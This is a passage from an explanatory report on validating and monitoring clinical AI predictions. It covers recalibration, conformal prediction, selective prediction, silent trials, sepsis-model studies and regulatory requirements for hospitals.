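| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 27 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 44 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 600 | 180 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 112 | 28% | 28% |
| All | 4,000 | 670 | 243 | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The AI predicted a 30% risk of bleeding for each of 600 patients, but only 60 (10%) bled. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 8% to 13%, so chance can't explain the gap. With only 20 such patients, two of whom bled, the interval would be 1% to 32%, and the 30% prediction could still be right.

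Dividing every risk by three would correct the 30% group but lower the 60% group to 20%, when 28% of those patients bled. Statisticians usually correct the odds instead, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a risk *p*. A risk of 30% has odds of 0.43 and a risk of 10% has odds of 0.11, or 3.86 times lower. Dividing every patient's odds by 3.86 gives the last column of the table, which fits all four groups. The general form is

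ln(corrected odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted odds),

where *a* raises or lowers all the risks and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. In this example *a* is −1.35 and *b* is 1. *Perioperative risk scores* describes models that need a *b* below 1 because their predictions are too extreme. Such a model might predict nearly 100% where 75% of patients have the event, and nearly 0% where 25% do.

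The correction keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve a model that ranks them badly. It can still change their care a good deal. If doctors review everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would review 1,000 patients using the original scores and 400 using the corrected ones.

Errors of this size occur in practice. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* tested a tool developed in Sweden on 16,130 people who had come to an English hospital after harming themselves. The tool ranked them fairly well, but the 106 suicides within a year were 0.56 times the number predicted. *Machine Learning-Based Survival Prediction in Early-Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports a model that predicted an average five-year risk of death of 22.9% for a group of Chinese patients, 9.1% of whom died. In both studies, recalibration made the predicted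 and recorded rates match. However, a correction fitted to a group of patients will match that group's average almost automatically, so a hospital needs to test its correction on later patients.

A correction that works at one hospital may also be wrong at another. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models at 47 other hospitals. One model was adequately calibrated at only three hospitals, and the other two at nine each. The predicted risks were too low at some hospitals and too high at others, so no single correction would have worked everywhere.

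Recorded rates also depend on what doctors did with the predictions. If doctors lowered the dose for patients with a predicted bleeding risk of 30%, and this reduced the recorded rate to 10%, the AI would seem to have overestimated the risk. Correcting its scores to 10% would then remove the warning that led doctors to lower the dose. Using records from before doctors saw the scores avoids this problem.

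### What a 10% risk means for one patient

Suppose the woman's corrected risk of bleeding is 10%. She takes ibuprofen, as did 100 of the 600 patients in her group, but the AI doesn't use that information. If 35 of those 100 patients bled and 25 of the other 500 did, the group's overall rate was 10%, as predicted. But the rate was 35% for patients on ibuprofen and 5% for the rest, so the prediction was too low for patients on ibuprofen and too high for the others.

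An AI that gave all 4,000 patients a risk of 6.1% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help clinicians decide which patients to watch. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that a model's output for a patient is an average over the people in its training data. Adding ibuprofen to the model would improve that average, but patients in each new group would still differ in ways nobody recorded. A hospital can at least check calibration separately in groups where an error would be dangerous, such as patients with weak kidneys.

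### Impossible and missing inputs

Software can withhold a prediction when an input is impossible or missing, the patient is unlike those in the AI's data, or the AI's confidence is low. Inputs are the easiest of these to check. As with a dose rule, software can reject an impossible value before the AI calculates anything.

A missing value is easy to overlook because many models replace it with a typical one, and the resulting score looks like any other. The software therefore has to check the original record for missing values before anything replaces them.

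When a test result is missing, the software can calculate the risk twice, with a low and a high value for that result. This is more selective than withholding every prediction with a missing input, which would leave many patients without a prediction. Suppose a patient has no creatinine result, and doctors act when the risk is above 20%. If her risk is 4% with healthy kidneys and 22% with failing ones, the missing result could change what doctors do, so the software should ask for a blood test. If the two risks are 4% and 6%, it can show the prediction with a note about the missing result.

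### Patients unlike those in the data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for patients or images that differ from those the AI learned from. Unlike the outlier check on treatments, it flags an unusual patient whatever the AI recommends. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* gives the example of a limb X-ray uploaded by mistake to a chest X-ray system.

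One score in that system is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how much each feature varies and how features vary together. In a children's hospital, for example, an age of three and a weight of 60 kg are both common, but a three-year-old who weighs 60 kg is very unusual. Separate limits on age and weight would pass the record, but its distance would be large. The software withholds the prediction if the distance exceeds a threshold.

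Another of its scores is the AI's highest predicted probability. This is simple to use but can fail on unfamiliar cases. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns that a tumour classifier may confidently name the wrong type when the sample's true type is missing from the training data.

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, compared six ways of finding failures in an AI that a Houston cancer centre uses to outline the liver on CT scans. They tested the methods on scans from 400 of the centre's patients and 100 patients scanned at 69 other sites in seven countries. Three readers graded the outlines, 18 of which needed major editing. One method used the AI's own confidence. The most successful method measured how much of the outlines from five versions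 of the AI, trained on different parts of the data, lay within 2 mm of each other.

| | AI's own confidence | Agreement between five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, Houston | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Failures detected, other sites | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Good outlines flagged, Houston | 20% | 12% |
| Good outlines flagged, other sites | 48% | 23% |

The AI's confidence predicted failures little better than guessing. Checking agreement caught all 18 failures, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 81%. Because failures were rare, only about one in five of its flags was correct. That may be acceptable, since a radiologist can check an outline quickly. Bennett and colleagues warn that the threshold may stop working when the model changes, and that finding enough failures to set a new one takes a lot of time.

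### Answering fewer patients with fewer errors

Selective prediction means withholding predictions with low confidence. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes the aim as controlling errors among the predictions a system shows, while showing as many as possible. These goals conflict. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 diagnoses, 100 of them wrong, and the hospital withholds the least confident ones first. Withholding more diagnoses can catch more of the 100 errors, but it can also hide more of the 900 correct diagnoses.

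| Share answered | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 140 |
| 60% | 18 | 3% | 318 |
| 40% | 4 | 1% | 504 |

The first 200 withheld diagnoses include 60 errors, but the next 200 include only 22 and the 200 after those only 14, so catching each further error means withholding more correct answers. How quickly the error rate falls depends on how well the confidence score separates wrong answers from right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared such scores for AI that screens eye images for glaucoma. When the AI answered 90% of cases, its error rate was 14.5% with its ordinary confidence score and 10.8% with a score from repeated runs on slightly altered copies of each image. Even with the better score, it could answer only about 61% of cases at an error rate of 5%.

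A Dutch breast screening study, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used AI alone for examinations where it was certain and left the rest to two radiologists. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht to set the thresholds. In the other half, the AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. The combined method found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and called back almost the same share of women for more tests. The AI distinguished cancers from normal examinations better when it was certain (an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) than when it was uncertain (0.87).

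The workload fell by more than a third, but the thresholds came from the same screening unit and years as the test, so another unit would need to set its own. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. For 19% of the women called back, AI alone would have made that decision, which many might not accept.

Studies like this one assume that people judge the withheld cases as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of patients with breathing failure. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its prediction. Replacing the wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you" brought accuracy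 part of the way back up. But clinicians who saw the message left more patients without a needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did.

They may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The experiment also used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no working system could do. A hospital should therefore treat error rates like those in the invented table as covering only the cases where the system gives a prediction, and separately measure what happens in the cases where it withholds one.

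### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses data from local patients to decide how large the set must be. Suppose an AI estimates how likely it is that a swollen leg is caused by a clot, a skin infection or a burst cyst behind the knee. The hospital accepts that the set will omit the true cause for 10% of patients. The most common version, split conformal prediction, then has four steps.

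1. Collect 999 local patients with a known cause, none of whom the developers used to train the AI.
2. Run the AI on each patient and calculate a score, 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause. If it gave a clot 90% and the patient had a clot, the score is 0.1. High scores mean bad predictions.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900 as the cut-off. If the result is not a whole number, round it up.
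4. For a new patient, include every cause whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 30%.

| Clot | Infection | Cyst | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 12% | 6% | Clot |
| 48% | 41% | 11% | Clot or infection |
| 34% | 33% | 33% | Any of the three |

A check could pass the first patient's diagnosis and hold the other two for a doctor to review. With a lower cut-off, some sets would be empty, and the check should hold those cases too.

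The method guarantees that the set will contain the true cause for at least 90% of new patients on average. It assumes that the new patient and the 999 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if the hospital had drawn them all at random from the same population. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 900 and falling at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the AI is inaccurate, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

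The 90% is an average over many possible groups of 999 patients. For any one group, the true figure will usually be between 88% and 92%. For a group of only 99, it could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The 90% guarantee also applies to all the sets together, so accuracy among the single diagnoses that the check passes can be below 90%. Suppose half the patients get a single diagnosis and half get all three. A set with all three can't be wrong, so if 10% of all sets are wrong, one in five of the single diagnoses is wrong. If the hospital wants at most 10% errors among single diagnoses, it has to measure their error rate directly.

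### When 90% overall hides a weak group

Coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the truth, though papers on selective prediction often use the word for the share of patients for whom a model gives an answer. Suppose coverage is 92% in nine tenths of patients and 72% in the rest. Out of 10,000 patients, 8,280 of the 9,000 in the larger group and 720 of the 1,000 in the smaller group have a correct set. Overall coverage is then 90%, even though the sets are wrong for 28% of the smaller group.

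*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gap. The researchers predicted deaths from first-day intensive care data on 106,488 patients at 82 hospitals, using separate hospitals for training the models, setting the cut-offs and testing. In one analysis, overall coverage was 89.5%, close to the 90% target, but coverage among patients who died was 16.1%. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have given about the same overall coverage.

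A hospital can set a separate cut-off for each group. When You and colleagues did this for groups defined by both predicted risk and outcome, coverage among patients who died rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both death and survival, which reflects the uncertainty but gives the doctor nothing to act on.

They also tried separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement in the record. With all hospitals combined, this reduced the largest gap between one model's coverage and 90% from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. Within individual hospitals, the average improvement was only about half a point. The combined figure looked better than the individual results because coverage that was too high at one hospital had offset coverage that was too low at another.

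### Moving the cut-off to another hospital

Patients at a new hospital may not be exchangeable with those used to set the cut-off. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% when a system for sorting skin lesions received images from a different device. The system also answered only 11.5% of cases, down from 32.4%, as a selective system should when images are unfamiliar. But its accuracy on the cases it did answer fell from 97.9% to 93.0%, which more than tripled the error rate.

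*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which coverage for a kidney disease model fell from 97% to 22% when researchers applied it to patients from another dataset. Two of the models tested still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The low coverage clearly showed that the new patients were different, but a hospital can measure coverage only once it knows the true diagnoses. Checking each patient's inputs can detect this difference earlier.

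Setting the cut-off again with local patients usually restores coverage, as *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) found for predictions of death from sepsis in four groups of patients. However, it can also leave far fewer patients with a single diagnosis. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one eye-scan model had coverage of 75.4% on a new dataset. Using 10% of the new scans to set the cut-off raised coverage to 95.4%, but the share of patients with a single diagnosis fell from 94.8% to 20.7%. The old cut-off had made the model appear much more certain about these scans than it was. Coverage can also fall within one hospital after it buys a new scanner, so the hospital has to measure it again from time to time.

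### Comparison models for imaging AI

Many of these methods need the AI's probabilities or access to its internal workings, which vendors often don't provide. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, instead trained five models to do the same job as a commercial AI that detects bleeding in the brain. All six read each CT scan, and the number of the five that agree with the commercial AI indicates how much a radiologist can trust its result. They tested this on 2,919 scans.

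| | All five models agree with the detector | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |
| Share wrong | 8.5% | 34.9% |

The detector was wrong four times as often when at least one model disagreed, so disagreement was a useful warning. But all five models shared 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. These errors mostly involved very small bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits. Adding more models of the same kind might not help much with such scans.

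Flagging every disagreement would also have sent 45% of the scans for extra review. Fang and colleagues therefore lowered confidence in a reported bleed only if at most two of the five models agreed, and in a clear scan only if none did. They then estimated the effect at different rates of bleeding, assuming that radiologists would correct any flagged errors. Where 5% of patients had a bleed, flags on reported bleeds improved accuracy by a relative 38%, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. Flags on clear scans improved it by only 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4%. At that rate, the detector was already right about 98% of the scans it called clear, so there were few errors to flag. An outpatient clinic might reasonably use only the flags on reported bleeds.

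Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from the same team, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after sale. It also notes that poor images and faulty input data can make an AI fail, so uncertainty is not the only thing to monitor. A hospital that wants to build its own monitor will probably find it hardest to get enough labelled data. In the brain-bleed study, four or five models were enough, but performance kept improving until they were trained on about 10,000 labelled scans. Each new use would need its own labelled data.

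## Testing the checks before they are used on patients

A check that works on its developer's computer can still fail on a ward, so a hospital should test it before clinicians rely on it. The hospital can do this in four stages: planting errors for the check to catch, replaying past cases, running the check silently on live data, and introducing it in a controlled way while measuring patient outcomes. Each stage takes more time and money than the one before and comes closer to real use.

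### Planted errors

The easiest test is to run the check on outputs that contain known mistakes. A tester takes sound recommendations, changes one thing in each and counts how many of the altered ones the check flags. The tester also runs the check on the originals to measure how often it raises false alarms. For the enoxaparin rule, the tester might change the interval from 24 hours to 12, enter the patient's weight in pounds, delete the creatinine result, or set the creatinine clearance to 29 in one copy and 31 in another. The altered recommendations should be in prose, as the AI would write them, so that the test includes the parser.

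A related test uses difficult inputs instead of incorrect ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that developers must document how an AI copes with inputs such as scans distorted by metal implants before the AI moves on from silent evaluation. For a check, a difficult input might be a patient with two conflicting weights, or one with no records at all.

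A check that catches all *n* wrong outputs in a test may still miss others. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit comes from the probability that a check with miss rate *m* catches all *n* wrong outputs, which is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives an *m* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Wrong outputs tested, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
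|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the errors are independent and of the kinds that will occur in use. Three hundred orders with the same altered interval repeatedly test one line of one rule in the check, so they don't show whether it catches wrong units or misread allergies.

Planted errors can't show how often the AI makes each kind of mistake, so they can't be used to estimate the checks' precision on the ward. They also cover only the mistakes the tester thinks of. If the tester also wrote the rules, the planted errors will probably miss the same mistakes the rules do. A pharmacist who has never seen the rules and works from the hospital's own incident reports is a better choice of tester.

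### Replay on past cases

In a replay, the AI and the check run on past patients' records, and reviewers judge the outputs. The mistakes are the AI's own, so a replay can estimate precision and the number of flags a pharmacist would have to handle each day.

The replay must give the software only the data that was in the record when the AI would have made its recommendation. Suppose a nurse takes blood from the woman with the clot at 7 a.m., the AI proposes a dose at 8, and the laboratory reports her creatinine at 9:30. If the database files the result under 7 a.m., the replay will give the check a clearance of 25 and count the check as successful, even though the result would not have been available on the ward at 8. Diagnosis codes cause a similar problem, since staff often enter them after the patient has gone home.

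A replay also can't show how patients would have fared if their doctors had seen the flags. A check that does well in a replay also doesn't always do as well in live use. Amazon Pharmacy found that MEDIC's check on typed directions had a lower detection rate in live use than offline.

### Sampling the outputs that passed

Reviewing only the outputs that the check flagged saves money on expert review and still gives the check's precision, but it makes the check look far better than it is. Suppose a replay produces 10,000 outputs, the check flags 500, and reviewers find that 150 of those are wrong. The precision is 30%. The sensitivity appears to be 100%, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,500 outputs and the only known errors are the ones the check caught.

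If the reviewers also examine a random sample of 400 of the 9,500 passed outputs and find four that are wrong, the error rate among passed outputs is about 1%, which implies that the checks missed about 95 wrong outputs.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Passed (estimated from the sample) | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 245 | 9,755 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity is then 150 out of 245, or 61%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only four errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, so the sensitivity could be from 38% to 85%. Reviewing 2,000 passed outputs and finding 20 errors would narrow that range to 51% to 72%, but it would take five times the work.

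Even a sample with no errors would leave the sensitivity uncertain. The 3/*n* rule also applies to passed outputs, so if none of 400 were wrong, up to 0.75% of the 9,500 could still be wrong. That is 71 misses, which would put the sensitivity at 68%.

Hospitals can find more errors in the same review time if, like the cardiology audit, they sample most heavily where errors are likely, for example among patients with missing results. Reviewers also shouldn't know which outputs the check flagged, because they may look less carefully at those that passed.

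Sampling remains useful after the check goes live. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by Thomas and colleagues in which consultants read cases a second time and staff tracked patients who came back, partly to find what the AI had missed.

### How much harm a miss would do

A sensitivity of 61% doesn't measure the harm from each miss, which may range from none to the patient's death. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (Schinkel, Reijers et al., 2026) proposes a way to judge the harm from an AI that advises emergency doctors on blood cultures. In a blood culture, the laboratory incubates a blood sample to see whether bacteria grow. The AI advises against taking the sample when it predicts less than a 5% chance of a positive result.

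The researchers plan to run the AI on the records of adults who visited the emergency department of St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands between January 2018 and July 2023. They will select every positive culture that the AI would have advised against. They don't need to sample, because the laboratory's results show which low-risk predictions were wrong. They will then exclude cultures that were positive only because of contamination, and patients for whom doctors wouldn't use the AI, such as those with a suspected infection of the heart's lining or valves.

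Two reviewers score each remaining case on nine questions, using a three-point scale. Three questions cover antibiotics: a poor first choice, a poor choice of narrow-spectrum drug, and too short a course. One covers unnecessary tests, and three cover a missed admission, extra days in hospital, and a worse outcome than expected. The last two cover overall harm and costs. If the reviewers give opposite scores on more than two questions, a panel of two independent specialists decides.

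About 11% of cultures were positive in an earlier population, and the AI identified more than 95% of those, so reviewers should need to read only about 0.6% of cases, or around 60 patients per 10,000 cultures.

The reviewers have to imagine the patient's care without a culture that she actually had. Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish what withholding it would have caused, that other experts might judge the same cases differently, and that errors on rare conditions may go unnoticed. One of the two reviewers appears to be Schinkel, who helped develop the AI. The protocol is meant to support a decision on whether to go ahead, but it sets no limit on the number of harmed patients above which the tool would be stopped. Unless the hospital sets one beforehand, people who have worked on the AI for years could find almost any result acceptable. The protocol was published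 in April 2026 and reports no results.

Hospitals could test an output check the same way. If the check missed an estimated 95 errors, staff would want to know whether the four they found were minor wording errors or double doses of an anticoagulant.

### Silent running

Silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, means operating a system on live patient data while hiding its outputs from the clinicians treating those patients. It exposes the software to results that arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected format.

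In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues show how much it can matter to test an AI before using it on patients. They had developed one that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that needs surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions for new patients at the clinic, and the doctors treated those patients without seeing the predictions.

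| Test | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same kidneys after changes to the model and images | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the AI flagged every kidney as obstructed. The trial patients were younger than the original ones, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before the AI read them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

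They had found this repair by working on the images from the first trial, so those images could no longer provide an independent test. The second silent trial independently confirmed the repair, although the AI still cleared a smaller share of unobstructed kidneys than it had in the original test.

A similar fault could make a check pass everything. If the laboratory changes the code for its creatinine test, a badly written kidney rule will find no results and raise no flags. A sudden drop in flags during silent running would reveal the problem, which would be missed by testing only with planted errors that use the old code.

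El Arab and colleagues reviewed evidence up to February 2026 on how clinical AI performs after development. Only 18 studies met their criteria, most from high-income countries and many about medical imaging. Good results on past data were often not repeated in later tests, and silent trials vary in method and have no common standard. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also reports a shortage of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety. Some hospitals now start with a silent trial. An NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* first ran its AI in shadow mode and used the findings to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case.

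A silent run has to last long enough to include plenty of wrong outputs. If 2.45% of the AI's outputs are wrong, as in the invented replay, the hospital needs about 12,200 outputs to see 300 errors. At 100 outputs a day, that takes four months.

If clinicians already use the AI but the check's flags are hidden from them, a hidden flag may be the only warning of a real overdose. The hospital should decide in advance who reads the flags, how soon, and when that person must phone the ward. It can reduce this risk by testing the check before clinicians see the AI's outputs.

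### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. An external validation in 2021 found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, and that its predicted risks were badly calibrated. Kwong and colleagues cite the model as a warning against using AI before rigorous outside testing. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the alert may add little.

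In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it. To compare the four health systems, the researchers chose for each one the alert threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

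| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The old version ran silently alongside the new one. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%, and the new version did better at every site. When the new version correctly predicted sepsis, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture.

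The thresholds are a strong reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have learned this from another hospital's published AUC.

The 60% is also somewhat high. The model gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

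Doctors could see the new version's alerts during the study, which may have improved its results. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction, so if an alert led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, those orders could help the alert count as correct. The effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

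A silent test avoids this problem. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston while its scores were hidden. They analysed the data in two ways.

| | One result per hospital stay | One result per hourly prediction |
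|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The first analysis, which is the usual one, takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and ignores false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis often went home within a few hours, so the software had little time to raise a false alert about them. The second analysis tests, hour by hour, whether an alert would be followed by sepsis within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues also found a precision of only 2% to 4% when they used individual scores to predict sepsis in the next four hours, though their AUCs were higher, at 0.75 to 0.86.

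Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones. The drop may overstate the harm of muting, since a doctor who has examined the patient after the first alert may not need the second. Hospitals should still test muting before using it.

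When an output check reruns with every new blood result, testers face the same question of how to count false alarms. Ten flags on one order could count as ten false alarms or one, and the test plan should specify which before anyone sees the results. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new sepsis model, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

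### Controlled introduction

A silent run can't show whether doctors act on flags, how long held orders wait or whether fewer patients are harmed, because clinicians don't see the flags. A controlled introduction can measure these by giving the check to some wards, preferably chosen at random, while others go without it for a few months. Assigning the check by ward usually works better than assigning it by order, because a doctor who has just seen a kidney warning may dose the next patient more carefully even if the check is off for that patient's order.

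Trials that measure patient outcomes need many patients. A trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious bleeds from 5% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if it randomises whole wards. Detecting a fall in the share of harmful orders that doctors sign, from 2% to 0.8%, would take only about 1,500 orders in each group. *AI as an intervention* similarly suggests that silent trials measure an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters, and it notes that randomised trials of AI are expensive.

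Fewer harmful orders are good evidence of benefit only if the check causes little harm elsewhere. In the hypothetical replay, 350 of the 500 flagged outputs were correct. If the check holds all 500, the trial should also record how long patients with correct outputs wait for treatment. A cautious hospital could start by annotating flagged outputs, then begin holding them once it knows how quickly pharmacists can review them.

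The comparison wards also help when a flag for a predicted risk looks like a false alarm because it prevented the harm. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse.

A randomised trial is also testing the Dutch blood culture AI, to see whether patients do no worse, within a set margin, when doctors use it. Schinkel and colleagues matched their questions to that trial's outcomes. El Arab and colleagues report that trials of systems that monitor clinical AI are largely absent, so a hospital that introduces an output check will find few results from elsewhere to rely on.

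### What the law and accreditors require

Neither US nor EU rules require a separate check on each output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Software for clinicians is exempt from the device rules only if it meets all four criteria in the FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026, version of 29 January).

1. It does not process medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
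2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs and how they built and tested it. The output should also identify missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. The clinician must be able to review the reasoning, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to confirm that she did.

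Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. In one of the FDA's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours remains a device. A model that warns of sepsis a few hours ahead seems to be one too. The enoxaparin order is harder to classify.

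A check is also software, so the same criteria apply to it. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about contraindications based on the current drug label. The enoxaparin rule does something close to this when it annotates an order. A check that blocked orders might fail the third criterion, because it would override the doctor's judgement. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't set out what the maker of a regulated device has to prove.

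The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes much medical software. Developers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and override its outputs. The FDA's criterion also requires that a person be able to step in. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

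The closest guidance to the tests described here comes from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of clinicians, companies and others. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, summarises it. Under the guidance, hospitals should validate an AI on their own patients and workflows before using it, then keep monitoring its accuracy and bias, more often for tools closer to patient care. The summary mentions no check on individual outputs, and the guidance leaves many details to hospitals.

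It is also voluntary for now, because the Joint Commission has not made it a condition of accreditation. Palmieri and colleagues still expect it to matter in court, since judges may use it to decide what reasonable care requires. They cite a survey in which 61% of US hospitals that used AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had tested it for bias. Nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of those lack the staff to run these tests. The Coalition has proposed private laboratories to test AI systems for many hospitals, but the Trump administration opposes the plan, and critics worry that the laboratories would favour the largest vendors. A shared laboratory could run planted errors and replays for every hospital, but the Epic results suggest that each hospital would still have to set its own thresholds.

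## Errors that pass the checks, and whether clinicians catch them

When a wrong output passes every check, the clinician is the last person who can stop it. Adding more checks can reduce such errors to very few only if the checks miss different errors.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a check misses 20% of an AI's harmful recommendations, or 40 out of 200, and the hospital adds a second check that also misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the second check catches 80% of the errors that the first let through, and only 4% pass both. If the two checks miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and a correlation *r* between the misses (counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0),

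share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

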